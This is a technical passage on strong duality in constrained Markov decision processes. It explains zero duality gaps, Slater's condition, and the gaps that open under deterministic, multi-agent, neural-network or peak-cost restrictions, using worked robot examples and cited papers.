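*Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* (1989) proves the same limit for long-run average costs if every deterministic stationary policy settles into a single set of states. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) applies the same count when the objective is the average over the worst part of the reward distribution, and finds that one randomised state is enough.

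### The proof of a zero gap

Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero by studying how the best feasible reward depends on the budget. They assume bounded rewards and Slater's condition, which requires that some policy strictly satisfy every constraint. Let P*(b) be the best reward of any policy with V_c ≤ b. For the two-route robot, P*(b) = 4 + 0.6b up to a budget of 10 and stays at 10 after that.

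The main step is to show that P*(b) is concave. Take two budgets b₁ and b₂ with optimal policies π₁ and π₂, and a weight θ between 0 and 1. The weighted average of the two occupancy measures, θρ₁ + (1 − θ)ρ₂, still satisfies the flow equations, because they are linear. It therefore belongs to some policy π_θ. The reward and cost of π_θ are the weighted averages of the rewards and costs of π₁ and π₂, so its cost is at most θb₁ + (1 − θ)b₂, and

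P*(θb₁ + (1 − θ)b₂) ≥ θP*(b₁) + (1 − θ)P*(b₂).

This inequality is the definition of concavity. If no policy can meet one of the budgets, the best reward for that budget counts as minus infinity, so the inequality holds trivially.

For the rest, Paternain and colleagues cite the Fenchel–Moreau theorem from convex analysis, but with one budget a tangent line is enough. A concave function never rises above its tangent. If it has a kink at b, several lines touch it there without crossing it, and any of them will do. Let λ* be the slope of such a line at b. The slope can't be negative, because a larger budget never lowers the best reward. So for every other budget b′,

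P*(b′) ≤ P*(b) + λ*(b′ − b).

Now take any policy π, feasible or not, and set b′ to its cost V_c(π). The policy is feasible for that budget, so its reward is at most P*(V_c(π)), and

V_r(π) ≤ P*(b) + λ*(V_c(π) − b).

Moving the last term to the left gives L(π, λ*) ≤ P*(b). This holds for every policy π, so d(λ*) ≤ P*(b). Since D* is at most d(λ*), we have D* ≤ P*(b). Weak duality gives D* ≥ P*(b), so D* = P*(b).

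The tangent requires Slater's condition, which ensures that budgets slightly below b are still feasible. The function is therefore finite on both sides of b, so the tangent cannot be vertical.

Paternain and colleagues also measured the duality gap in a small simulated world. An agent had to reach a goal by one of two bridges, and the shorter route crossed a bridge that it had to avoid with 99% probability. They adjusted the Lagrange multiplier step by step and, at each value, found the best path exactly with a shortest-path algorithm. The gap fell effectively to zero. It shrank more slowly when they replaced the exact search with a single step of policy improvement. The slower decline reflects imperfect maximisation at each value of the multiplier and does not contradict the theorem.

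### What was known before 2019

Much of this theorem is older than the paper. For finite problems, a zero gap follows directly from the duality theorem for linear programs. Ding and colleagues call the proof standard and cite Altman's 1999 book. For countably many states, Altman showed that the linear program and its dual have no gap under certain conditions on the process's long-run behaviour.

Earlier work had also covered continuous states and actions. *Constrained Markov control processes with randomized discounted cost criteria* (2014) proves strong duality on Borel spaces, a very general class that includes ordinary continuous spaces, and allows unbounded costs and a random discount factor. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2018) reviews the extensive earlier work on such problems and shows that an optimal stationary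 policy exists under weaker conditions than before, including for some unbounded rewards. The proof by Paternain and colleagues takes its central fact, that the set of occupancy measures is convex when states and actions are continuous, from a 1988 paper by Borkar.

Their paper's main contributions are a short proof of the theorem in reinforcement learning terms, a bound on the loss from representing policies with a neural network, and an analysis, based on both results, of algorithms that learn the Lagrange multiplier.

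### The gap as the value of mixing

The proof used only the property that, for any two permitted policies in a CMDP, some permitted policy has a reward and cost equal to the averages of theirs. This suggests a way to interpret the duality gap for any set of policies, including sets without this property.

Suppose a safety office has approved only three settings for the two-route robot, with shares of fast trips of 0, 0.1 and 0.5. Their costs are 0, 1 and 5, and their rewards are 4, 4.6 and 7. The best approved setting within a budget of 2 has a reward of 4.6. If the robot may instead draw a setting at random at the start of each episode, it can choose the 0.5 setting with probability 0.4 and the 0 setting otherwise. Its expected cost is 2, and its expected reward is 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 4 = 5.2.

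The dual value D* for the three settings is also 5.2. At a multiplier of 0.6, all three have a Lagrangian of 5.2. A lower multiplier raises the Lagrangian of the 0.5 setting, and a higher one raises those of the other two. Since P* = 4.6, the gap is 0.6, which is the reward lost because the robot is not allowed to mix settings.

The same holds for any policy set. At a fixed price, the Lagrangian of a mixture is the average of its members' Lagrangians, and an average can't exceed the largest value in it. Allowing mixtures therefore leaves d(λ) unchanged at every price, and so leaves D* unchanged. It may raise P*, however. Once mixtures are allowed, the best reward is a concave function of the budget, because the policies for any two budgets can themselves be mixed, and the tangent argument shows that the gap is zero. It follows that

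D* = the best expected reward of any mixture that meets the budget on average,

and the duality gap is the difference between this reward and that of the best single policy. The regularity conditions are mild. Values must be bounded, and either the policy set is finite or some policy in it has slack. In an infinite set, the best mixture may only approach D* without reaching it.

With one budget, the best mixture needs at most two policies, and with m budgets it needs at most m + 1. The duality gap depends only on which policies the designer permits, not on how hard it is to find good ones.

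In a standard CMDP, every mixture of policies has an occupancy measure, and the formula for π(a | s) turns that measure into a single stationary randomised policy with the same expected reward and cost. Mixing therefore adds nothing in expectation, and the duality gap is zero. Only the expected values are guaranteed to match. In the two-route robot example, drawing one policy per episode and tossing a coin before every trip can give the same V_c but very different chances of a bad episode.

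*Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities* (2023) gives a related condition for policies with adjustable parameters, such as neural network weights. Strong duality holds if Slater's condition holds and the occupancy measures of the available policies, together with their limit points, form a convex set. Convexity means that the set already contains the occupancy measure of every mixture. The gap can also be zero without convexity. The occupancy measures of the three approved settings don't form a convex set, but with a budget of 1 there is no gap, because the 0.1 setting earns 4.6 and no mixture within the budget earns more.

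### Slater's condition and the size of the price

Slater's condition also limits how high the optimal price can be. Let π̃ be a policy with V_c(π̃) = b − ξ, where ξ > 0 is its slack. Since the gap is zero and d(λ*) is the maximum of the Lagrangian over all policies,

P* = d(λ*) ≥ L(π̃, λ*) = V_r(π̃) + λ*ξ.

Rearranging gives

λ* ≤ (P* − V_r(π̃)) / ξ.

Ding and colleagues prove this bound for CMDPs. For the two-route robot, the policy that never goes fast earns 4 and has a slack of 2, so λ* is at most (5.2 − 4)/2 = 0.6, which is its exact value.

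A designer doesn't know P* in advance, but can use any upper bound on it to bound λ*. No policy can earn more than 10, so λ* ≤ (10 − 4)/2 = 3. Using the dual value d(0.7) = 5.4 instead tightens the bound to 0.7. These bounds are useful because many learning algorithms need a cap on the multiplier, and a cap below λ* would leave the penalty too weak.

With several budgets, the same argument bounds the sum of the multipliers. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) derives this bound, where ξ is the smallest slack that π̃ has on any constraint. In the variant with a corridor budget of 2 and an energy budget of 2.3, the robot that never goes fast uses 2 units of energy, so its smallest slack is 0.3. The best feasible reward is 4.6, so the two multipliers add up to at most (4.6 − 4)/0.3 = 2. The bound is again exact, since the energy multiplier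 is 2 and the corridor multiplier is zero.

Ding and colleagues consider Slater's condition mild in practice, because a designer usually knows some policy that is safely within the limit. For a robot, staying parked is often such a policy. The condition fails if the budget equals the lowest cost any policy can achieve. It also fails if the designer requires the cost to be exactly 2 and writes this as two inequalities, V_c ≤ 2 and V_c ≥ 2, because no policy can satisfy both strictly.

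### A budget with no slack

With a budget of 0, the two-route robot has only one feasible policy, which is never to go fast, and P* = 4. No policy has slack. The dual function is

d(λ) = 10·max(1 − λ, 0.4),

which falls to 4 at λ = 0.6 and stays there. So D* is also 4 and the gap is still zero, but every price from 0.6 upwards is optimal. This is true of finite problems in general. As *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2012) points out, linear programming duality does not depend on Slater's condition. The gap is zero whenever a feasible policy exists, and what the designer loses without slack is the upper limit on the price.

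With continuous actions, the duality gap can be zero even though no finite multiplier attains the dual value. Suppose a robot chooses a speed u between 0 and 1 at every step and earns u at a cost of u², again with γ = 0.9 and a budget of 0. The only feasible speed is 0, so P* = 0. For any multiplier λ of at least 0.5, the best speed is 1/(2λ) and d(λ) = 2.5/λ, which approaches 0 as λ grows but is always positive. The robot still moves at a speed of 0.05 when λ = 10 and 0.005 when λ = 100, so an algorithm that raised λ until the robot met the budget would never finish.

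If no policy can meet the budget, the dual function has no lower bound. With a budget of −1, for example, the two-route robot's dual function is 4 − λ for λ ≥ 0.6, which falls indefinitely as λ grows. A multiplier λ that keeps rising during training can therefore mean either that the budget is infeasible or that it is feasible but leaves no slack.

### Long-run averages

Many applications have no natural discount factor, and the designer cares about the long-run average reward and cost per step. An occupancy measure is then the long-run share of steps spent on each state-action pair. Whether the zero-gap argument still holds depends on which sets of states the agent can enter but never leave.

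The simplest case is a unichain problem, where every deterministic stationary policy eventually settles into the same set of states wherever it starts. Altman's book shows that such problems have an equivalent linear program, so strong duality follows as before. Many recent papers on learning algorithms for average rewards, including several from 2025 and 2026, rely on the unichain assumption or a stronger one.

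*Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) proves strong duality under the weaker assumption that the problem is weakly communicating. This means the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good. Under this assumption, the occupancy measures of stationary policies may not form a convex set, and an optimal stationary policy may not exist.

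Their example has two states, which could be a charging dock and a hall. A robot starts at the dock and must spend at least half of its steps charging. Written as a budget, every other step costs 1 and the average cost may be at most 0.5. Each step of work in the hall earns 1, and each move between the dock and the hall takes a step that earns nothing. If the robot leaves the dock with probability 1% per step and the hall with a slightly higher probability, it charges exactly half of the time and earns 0.49 per step. Lower probabilities waste fewer steps on moving and bring the reward closer to 0.5. But if both probabilities are zero, the robot never leaves the dock and earns nothing, so no stationary policy reaches 0.5. A robot with a memory could reach it by alternating between the two places and staying a little longer each time.

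Yu and colleagues prove that the gap is still zero by comparing the occupancy measures of stationary policies with the full set of solutions to the flow equations. These occupancy measures can miss some boundary points of the set, but they include its whole interior and all its corners. Because they include the interior, stationary policies can get arbitrarily close to the best feasible reward, and P* is unchanged if it denotes the value they approach. The dual function is also unchanged, because some corner is always optimal for a fixed multiplier. Both values therefore equal those of a linear program, which has no gap. The theorem requires a feasible policy but not Slater's condition, although their learning algorithm assumes slack to bound the multiplier.

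Yu and colleagues leave open whether strong duality over stationary policies extends to general multichain problems, where the agent may end up in separate sets of states that it cannot move between. It can fail if we change their example slightly so that the robot can never return after leaving the dock. A stationary policy with any positive chance of leaving at each step will eventually leave and never charge again. The only feasible stationary policy is therefore to stay at the dock forever, so P* = 0. If the robot instead follows a mixture, staying forever with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaving at once, it charges half of the time on average and earns 0.5. Under the mixture interpretation, D* = 0.5, so the gap is 0.5. With discounting, the gap would vanish because the robot could choose a chance of leaving that divides its discounted time in any proportion.

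A method that returns a mixture of policies doesn't need a stationary policy that performs as well as the mixture. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2026) takes this approach for general average-reward problems. Its algorithm samples transitions from a simulator, solves an unconstrained problem at each of a series of Lagrange multipliers and returns a mixture of the resulting policies. If the policy may exceed the limit by a small error ε, the number of samples grows roughly as 1/ε². If it must meet the limit exactly while its reward is within ε of the best, the number grows as 1/(ε²ζ²), where ζ is the largest margin by which any policy meets the limit. The paper also proves a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid this dependence in the worst case. Halving ζ therefore means that learning a policy that fully respects the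 limit takes about four times as many samples.

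## When a restricted set of policies opens a gap

The zero-gap theorem assumes that the agent may use any policy, including a randomised one. Suppose the two-route robot has to use a stationary deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. With one state, there are only two such policies: always go fast or never go fast. Always going fast has a cost of 10, which exceeds the budget of 2, so the robot can never go fast and P* falls from 5.2 to 4.

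For every value of the Lagrange multiplier, one of these two policies maximises the Lagrangian even when randomising is allowed, so D* stays at 5.2 and the duality gap is 1.2. In any finite CMDP, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal for each multiplier, so a ban on randomising leaves D* unchanged and can lower P* but not raise it.

A looser budget can widen the gap. For any budget b below 10, the best deterministic reward is still 4 while D* is 4 + 0.6b, so the gap is 0.6b. It reaches 5.4 at a budget of 9 and drops to zero at 10, where always going fast becomes feasible.

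### A clock instead of a coin

A robot whose choices can depend on the time step can do much better without randomising. A fast trip at step t adds 0.9ᵗ to the discounted cost, so the robot needs a fixed set of steps whose discounted costs add up to 2. Fast trips at steps 0, 1 and 22 cost 1 + 0.9 + 0.098 = 1.998 and bring the reward to 5.199. Adding step 62 and increasingly sparse later steps brings the cost to exactly 2 and the reward to 5.2, which closes the gap.

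If γ is at least 0.5, such a schedule exists for every budget up to the maximum cost, because the weights of all later steps add up to at least the weight of the current one. With heavier discounting, the robot can't always use its whole budget. If γ = 0.4 and the budget is 0.8, a fast trip at step 0 costs 1, which is over the budget, and going fast at every later step costs only 0.67 in total, so a gap of 0.08 remains.

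The schedule also changes how the fast trips are spread across episodes. If an episode ends after each step with probability 0.1, every episode begins with a fast trip, nine in ten include a second, and about one in ten includes a third. Under the coin toss, 29% of episodes had no fast trip.

Letting the policy depend on time doesn't help an agent that makes only one decision. The robot that may enter a hospital ward has one chance to deliver, at a discounted cost of 0.9. With a budget of 0.2, a deterministic robot can never deliver and earns nothing, but a randomised one can deliver in two episodes out of nine and earn 2 on average.

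### Finding the best deterministic policy

Engineers may still prefer to give up some reward for a deterministic policy. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, describes such policies as predictable, easy to implement and useful for coordinating several agents, and gives a self-driving car that changes lanes at random as an example of what to avoid. A tester can also replay a situation and expect a deterministic policy to make the same decision.

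Finding the best such policy is difficult. McMahan credits Feinberg (2000) with proving that the problem is NP-hard for an expected-cost budget, although linear programming solves the randomised version efficiently. A small example shows why. A robot visits three wards in turn and decides in each whether to deliver. The deliveries earn rewards of 6, 10 and 12 and cost 1, 2 and 3. The budget is 5, and there is no discounting.

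A randomised robot can start with the deliveries that earn the most per unit of cost. It always delivers in the first two wards and delivers in the third with probability 2/3, which earns 24 on average. A deterministic robot must either always or never deliver in each ward. Its best choice is to skip the first and deliver in the other two, which earns 22, so the gap is 2.

This choice is the knapsack problem of finding the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. With 50 wards there are about 10¹⁵ subsets, too many to check one by one. Searching by changing the multiplier doesn't work either. Any multiplier low enough to make the third delivery worthwhile also makes the first one worthwhile, so "skip the first ward" is never the best policy.

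McMahan gives an algorithm that gets arbitrarily close to the best deterministic policy in polynomial time. It looks for the lowest-cost policy that earns a required reward, and it adds that requirement to the state. At each step the agent chooses an action and sets a reward target for each possible next state, so that the immediate reward plus the average of these targets meets the current target. There are too many combinations of targets to try, so the algorithm sets them one state at a time and rounds the running total. Because it rounds only rewards, the errors reduce the reward but don't make the policy exceed the cost budget.

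The guarantee covers problems with finitely many states and actions, known transition probabilities and a fixed number of steps H, and the policy may depend on the history. (McMahan notes that the method extends to infinite discounted problems.) It comes in two versions:

- If the largest reward is at most polynomial in the size of the problem, the policy earns within ε of the best deterministic reward.
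- If rewards are non-negative, the policy earns at least a fraction 1 − ε of the best deterministic reward.

McMahan argues that these conditions on rewards are necessary. The method also handles limits that must hold with certainty, either at the end of an episode or throughout it. It does not handle a limit on the probability of exceeding the budget, or two or more of the supported limits together, for which even approximation is provably hard.

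The running time is polynomial but can still be very long. In the first version, it grows as H⁷S⁵A(r_max/ε)³, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and r_max is the largest reward. With 10 steps, 100 states, five actions, rewards up to 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 5 × 10²⁰, ignoring constants. McMahan describes a quadratic speed-up, but the result still matters mainly because it settles a question open for nearly 25 years. It also does not change the duality gap, since the algorithm approximates the best deterministic reward and not D*.

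### Using randomness in the world

A deterministic policy can behave like a randomised one if the environment provides the randomness. Suppose the two-route robot stops at a slightly different point of the loading bay after each trip, and its position u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A policy that takes the fast route whenever u is below 0.2 is stationary and deterministic, yet it takes that route one time in five. Its reward is 5.2 and the gap is zero.

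Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*. They assume the problem is non-atomic, meaning that no single state has a positive probability of being the starting state or the next state. Every set of states with positive probability then contains a smaller set with a smaller positive probability, so a policy can divide the states in whatever proportions it needs. Motion with Gaussian noise satisfies this condition if the starting position is also drawn from a continuous distribution, but not if the robot always starts from exactly the same dock.

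Under this assumption, deterministic policies can achieve every combination of expected reward and cost that randomised policies can, and these combinations form a convex set. If some deterministic policy also satisfies the constraint strictly, the gap is zero. Rozada and colleagues credit Feinberg and Piunovskiy with showing that deterministic policies suffice. The usual proof fails because the occupancy measures of deterministic policies still don't form a convex set, so the new proof uses only the convexity of the set of achievable values.

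The theorem is less useful to someone who wants deterministic behaviour because it is predictable. A robot that goes fast when u is 0.199 and slow when it is 0.201 looks as random to a pedestrian as one that tosses a coin. The result also depends on how finely the robot can measure its position. If its sensor has three equally likely readings, a stationary rule can only produce fast shares of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and with a budget of 2 the robot's reward is again 4. With 1,000 readings, the loss is at most 0.006.

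### How well a neural network must approximate policies

A neural network policy π_θ has a finite list of parameters θ and can't represent every policy. Paternain and colleagues measure the shortfall as follows. A parametrisation is ε-universal if for every policy π there is some θ such that, in every state s,

∫ |π(a | s) − π_θ(a | s)| da ≤ ε.

With finitely many actions, the integral is a sum. If the best robot goes fast with probability 0.2 and the closest the network can get is 0.205, each of the two action probabilities is off by 0.005, so the total error is 0.01.

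Small errors can add up, because a wrong action may lead to a state that the original policy would never have visited. Paternain and colleagues show that the damage has a limit. If ρ and ρ_θ are the occupancy measures of π and its approximation, then

∫ |ρ(s, a) − ρ_θ(s, a)| ds da ≤ ε/(1 − γ).

Each step adds at most ε to the difference between the two distributions, so after t steps their state-action probabilities differ by at most (t + 1)ε. The discounted average of (t + 1)ε is ε/(1 − γ).

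For ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 1 at γ = 0.99. Two distributions can differ by at most 2, which happens when they don't overlap. The approximation may therefore spend up to 5% of its discounted time differently at γ = 0.9, and up to half at γ = 0.99. From γ = 0.995 upwards, the bound is at least 2 and gives no information.

These figures are worst cases. The two-route robot has only one state, so its error never exceeds 0.01. But suppose a robot drives along a ramp, where a single swerve takes it off the ramp permanently, and its network can't give any action a probability below 0.005. The best policy never swerves, but this robot swerves with probability at least 0.005 per step. At that minimum, it spends 4% of its discounted time off the ramp at γ = 0.9 and 33% at γ = 0.99.

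### The "almost zero" gap

Paternain and colleagues use this bound to limit what the designer loses by using a network. Let B_r and B_c be bounds on the size of the reward and cost at each step, and let D*_θ be the dual value when only network policies are allowed. Let λ_ε be the optimal multiplier after tightening the budget from b to b − B_c ε/(1 − γ). If Slater's condition holds and the parametrisation is ε-universal, their theorem states that

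P* ≥ D*_θ ≥ P* − (B_r + λ_ε B_c) ε/(1 − γ),

where P* is still the best feasible reward over all policies. With several budgets, B_c is the largest of the cost bounds and the sum of the multipliers replaces λ_ε.

For the two-route robot with ε = 0.01, the tightened budget is 1.9 and λ_ε is 0.6. The loss is at most (1 + 0.6) × 0.1 = 0.16, so D*_θ lies between 5.04 and 5.2.

The upper bound holds because removing policies can only lower the dual function. The lower bound comes from approximating the best policy for the tightened budget with the network. The approximation may slightly exceed the tightened budget, but it stays within the original one. It also earns slightly less reward than the policy it approximates, and the multiplier limits the reward lost by tightening the budget. So the network can represent a feasible policy whose reward is close to P*. This argument also limits the gap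 between D*_θ and the reward of the best feasible network policy.

However, the printed bound seems to be missing a factor of 1/(1 − γ). The occupancy bound applies to shares of time, while V_r is a discounted sum, which is 1/(1 − γ) times the average reward under those shares. If the ramp robot earns 1 per step on the ramp and the cost constraint never binds, the best policy earns 100 at γ = 0.99 and the best network policy earns 67, a loss of 33, but the printed theorem allows a loss of only 1. The theorem is correct if values are per-step averages, but for discounted sums both the tightening and the loss should use ε/(1 − γ)². The figure of 0.16 for the two-route robot still holds because that robot's actions never change its state.

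In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) extend this result to objectives and constraints that emphasise bad outcomes, again with a loss of order ε/(1 − γ). They assume an ε-universal network, a feasible network policy and a stronger form of Slater's condition.

### What the theorem requires of a network

Few policy networks in use are ε-universal for a small ε. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. Suppose a robot should use the left door one time in five and the right door otherwise. A bell-shaped distribution wide enough to reach both doors will also steer the robot into the wall between them, and a narrow one will reach only one door.

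The definition is also very strict about sudden changes. If a robot goes fast when u is below 0.2 and slow otherwise, a network whose output varies continuously with u must pass through intermediate probabilities around 0.2, so its error there is at least 1 however large the network is. This hardly affects the robot's reward if it rarely stops near that point. The lower bound only requires a good approximation of the best policy for the tightened budget, so a network can fail to meet the definition and still lose very little reward.

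Paternain and colleagues tested less expressive policies in their world with two bridges by grouping neighbouring positions into blocks and making the agent use the same action probabilities throughout each block. The duality gap grew as the blocks became larger, and with very large blocks the agent could not learn a successful policy.

A tight safety budget also weakens the guarantee. If the two-route robot's budget were 0.05, tightening it by 0.1 would make it negative, and no policy could meet it. λ_ε would then be infinite, and the theorem would put no limit on the loss.

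Even with an expressive network, D*_θ assumes that training finds the exact maximum of the Lagrangian for each value of the multipliers. Paternain and colleagues relax this by assuming that training always comes within some δ of the maximum. Their bound on the dual value that their algorithm reaches then includes δ as an additional error, but the theorem does not guarantee that δ is small.

The ward robot shows how large δ can be. With a Lagrange multiplier of 5 and a budget of 0.2, its Lagrangian is 4.5pq + 1, where p is the probability of entering the ward and q is the probability of delivering once there. If training starts at p = q = 0, changing either probability alone has no effect on the Lagrangian, so the gradient is zero and the robot never learns to deliver. The Lagrangian stays at 1 while its maximum is 5.5, so δ is 4.5. The network can represent the best policy exactly, so ε is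 zero.

### Agents that randomise independently

A team's constrained problem can have a duality gap even if every agent is allowed to randomise. In *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024) study teams whose agents all see the same state but draw their actions independently. Chen et al. call the team's policy a product policy because the probability of a joint action is the product of the agents' individual probabilities.

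Their example has two agents, one state and γ = 0.5. It could describe two robots that lift crates together at dock A or dock B. They earn 1 at each step if they choose the same dock and nothing otherwise. Each dock also needs some service, so it incurs a cost of 1 at every step when the robots are not both there. The budget for each dock's total cost is 15/8, out of a maximum of 2.

Let p and q be the probabilities that the first and second robot choose dock A. The problem is to

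maximise 2pq + 2(1 − p)(1 − q)

subject to 2 − 2pq ≤ 15/8 and 2 − 2(1 − p)(1 − q) ≤ 15/8.

When the robots act independently, it is best for both to use the same policy, choosing one dock with probability 1/4 and the other with probability 3/4. This just meets the requirement for the less-visited dock, but the robots end up at different docks in 3/8 of all steps, so P* is 5/4. If they could share one coin toss, they would always choose a dock together and earn 2 while serving both docks.

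The dual value is also 2, so the gap is 3/4. As with the single robot, some deterministic policy is optimal for any fixed Lagrange multipliers. The robots can follow it without a shared coin because each only has to know its own part. Requiring independence therefore lowers P* but not the dual value. Chen and colleagues show that the gap is positive exactly when every optimal joint policy requires the agents to coordinate their random choices.

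Requiring the agents' policies to be independent adds quadratic equations to the linear program over occupancy measures. Chen and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm for this problem. The difficulty comes from combining independent policies with safety constraints, because the quadratic equations disappear when there is only one agent, and a deterministic policy solves the problem when there are no safety constraints.

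The gap also affects safety. In the example, the best response to any pair of unequal prices always sends both robots to dock A or always sends both to dock B, and either policy leaves one dock without service. When Chen and colleagues ran a standard method that adjusts the prices step by step, the robots switched between these two policies and never found a feasible one. They prove that in general the reward shortfall shrinks to zero with more iterations, but their bound on the constraint violation, weighted by caps on the multipliers, falls only to twice the duality gap.

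Their alternative method improves whichever safety score falls too far short and otherwise improves the reward, without using Lagrange multipliers. Neither method is better in general. In the two-dock example, the alternative comes close to the best independent policy from suitable starting points. In a second example, where the best joint policy is deterministic, the multiplier-based method succeeds in one iteration, while the alternative never reaches a feasible policy from certain starting points.

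Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues find that strong duality also fails in constrained Markov potential games, in which a single shared function tracks how each agent gains or loses by changing its own policy. They warn that methods relying on strong duality may be unsafe.

By contrast, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) proves strong duality for cooperating agents that may have different information. The proof relies on a minimax theorem that requires the set of team policies to be convex. A designer of such a team therefore has to check which joint policies the agents can carry out.

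A shared random seed would close the gap in the two-dock example, because the robots could then make the same draw without communicating. A shared clock would also work. If both robots go to dock A at even steps and dock B at odd steps, they always meet, earn 2 and incur costs of 2/3 for dock A and 4/3 for dock B, well within both budgets.

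## When the form of the safety constraint opens a gap

The proof of a zero gap averages occupancy measures, so it relies on V_r and V_c being linear functions of the same ρ. Many safety requirements lack this form. The highest cost in an episode does not depend on ρ alone, and the average cost of the worst steps is a nonlinear function of ρ. A designer who is unsure of the transition probabilities may also evaluate reward and cost under different ones, which gives a single policy two occupancy measures.

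The proof also works if the cost is a convex function of ρ, because the averaged measure then costs at most the average of the two costs. Suppose the two-route robot's cost is 10x² instead of 10x, where x is its share of fast trips, and the budget is 0.4. The best share is still 0.2. At a price of 1.5, the Lagrangian 4 + 6x − 1.5(10x² − 0.4) reaches its maximum of 5.2 only at x = 0.2, so the gap is zero and maximizing at this price gives only the right policy. However, the problem at a fixed price is no longer an ordinary MDP. *Double Duality*, by Li, Liu and colleagues, presents a primal-dual method for problems with convex objectives and constraints. A gap can open when the cost is concave instead.

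### A limit on the peak cost

Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that a limit on the peak cost can create a duality gap even in a two-state problem. Their example could describe a machine that is either running or shut down. At each step, a running machine can shut down permanently, for a reward of 4 and no cost, or keep running, for a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.5. The discount factor is 0.9, and the expected peak cost may be at most 0.4. Slater's condition holds because shutting down immediately has a peak cost of 0.

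Suppose the machine stops with probability p at every step. Its reward satisfies V_r = 4p + (1 − p)(8 + 0.9V_r), so

V_r = (8 − 4p)/(0.1 + 0.9p).

The peak cost is 0.5 if the machine runs at the first step and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 0.5(1 − p). The limit therefore requires p ≥ 0.2. Since the reward falls as p rises, the best choice is p = 0.2, and P* = 7.2/0.28 ≈ 25.7.

The Lagrangian is

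(8 − 4p)/(0.1 + 0.9p) − λ(0.5(1 − p) − 0.4).

For any fixed λ this is convex in p, so its maximum is at p = 0 or p = 1, where it equals 80 − 0.1λ and 4 + 0.4λ. These two lines cross at λ = 152, which gives D* = 64.8 and a gap of 39.1. (A sign error in the paper's appendix turns the price into −152, and its last line misprints the gap, but both optimal values are correct.)

If the Lagrange multiplier is below 152, the machine never stops, which breaks the limit, and if it is above 152, the machine stops at once and gets a reward of only 4. No multiplier leads to the best safe policy, p = 0.2. At a multiplier of 152, that policy's Lagrangian is 25.7, barely above the minimum of 25.3, so training that increases the Lagrangian moves away from it.

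The following table compares it with other policies, including one that changes its behaviour after the first step.

| Policy | Reward | Expected peak cost | Lagrangian at λ = 152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop | 80 | 0.5 | 64.8 |
| Stop at once | 4 | 0 | 64.8 |
| Stop with probability 0.2 at every step | 25.7 | 0.4 | 25.7 |
| Stop with probability 1/41 at every step | 64.8 | 0.488 | 51.5 |
| Stop with probability 0.2 at the first step, never later | 64.8 | 0.4 | 64.8 |

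The policies in the last two rows have the same occupancy measure and therefore the same reward, but different expected peaks. In a standard CMDP, the designer could replace the policy in the last row with the stationary one above it. Here, doing so would break the limit, because the stationary policy spreads its chance of stopping over many steps and so almost always runs at least once.

The gap also shows in how the best stationary reward depends on the limit b. For b between 0 and 0.5, this reward is (4 + 8b)/(1 − 1.8b), which curves upwards from 4 to 80. The dual value follows the straight line between these endpoints, which has slope 152 and reaches 64.8 at b = 0.4.

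The two-route robot has a similar gap if its episodes end after each step with probability 0.1 and at most half of them may include a fast trip. If the robot chooses its route at random before every trip, it can go fast with probability at most 1/11, and it earns at most 4.55. If it instead chooses once at the start of each episode, it can go fast throughout half of its episodes and earn 7, which is also the dual value.

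A limit on the expected peak is still a limit on an average, so individual runs can exceed it. The machine that stops with probability 0.2 at every step reaches a peak of 0.5 in 80% of its runs, although the limit is 0.4. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also calculate the peak by a recursion that takes the larger of the current cost and the expected peak from the next state onwards. This matches the expected peak in their example but can understate it when transitions are random. Suppose one step costs 0.5 and the next, which is the last, costs 1 or 0 with equal probability. The expected peak is 0.75, but the recursion without discounting gives 0.5 because the current cost and the expected next cost are both 0.5.

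### Adding memory to the state

The policy in the last row of the table uses only one fact about the past, whether the machine has already run. If the state includes this fact, the policy is stationary and the gap disappears. In general, a designer can add the highest cost so far to the state and count only the amount by which each step raises it. A step that costs 0.7 after an earlier peak of 0.5 then adds 0.2, and the increases over an episode add up to its peak cost. The constraint is now on an ordinary expected total, but the problem is larger. With 20 possible cost levels, a problem with 10,000 states grows to as many as 200,000.

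The same method handles a limit on the probability of failure. A flag in the state records whether the agent has already collided, so that only the first collision adds a cost of 1. The expected total cost then equals the probability of a collision. For the robot that gets stuck against a wall in one episode out of 200, this is 0.005, so a budget of 0.05 no longer rules out its policy. A limit on the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds some amount requires the state to include the running total, which takes far more memory than a single flag.

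Both methods need undiscounted charges. If the reward is discounted, reward and cost are again weighted differently over time. For episodes of fixed length, the designer can add the step number to the state and divide the charge at step t by γᵗ, which cancels the discounting. No correction is needed if γ represents a real chance that the episode ends.

The extra memory can also make the agent reckless. After the first collision, further ones don't count, so the best policy may stop avoiding them. Likewise, once the machine has run for one step, it never stops. A designer who cares about repeated collisions can set a separate budget for the total number, or end the episode at the first one.

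If the peak must never exceed the limit, a standard CMDP can express the constraint by assigning a cost of 1 to each step above the limit and setting the budget to 0. For the machine, the dual function is then the larger of 80 − 10λ and 4. It falls to 4, the reward of the only safe policy, at λ = 7.6.

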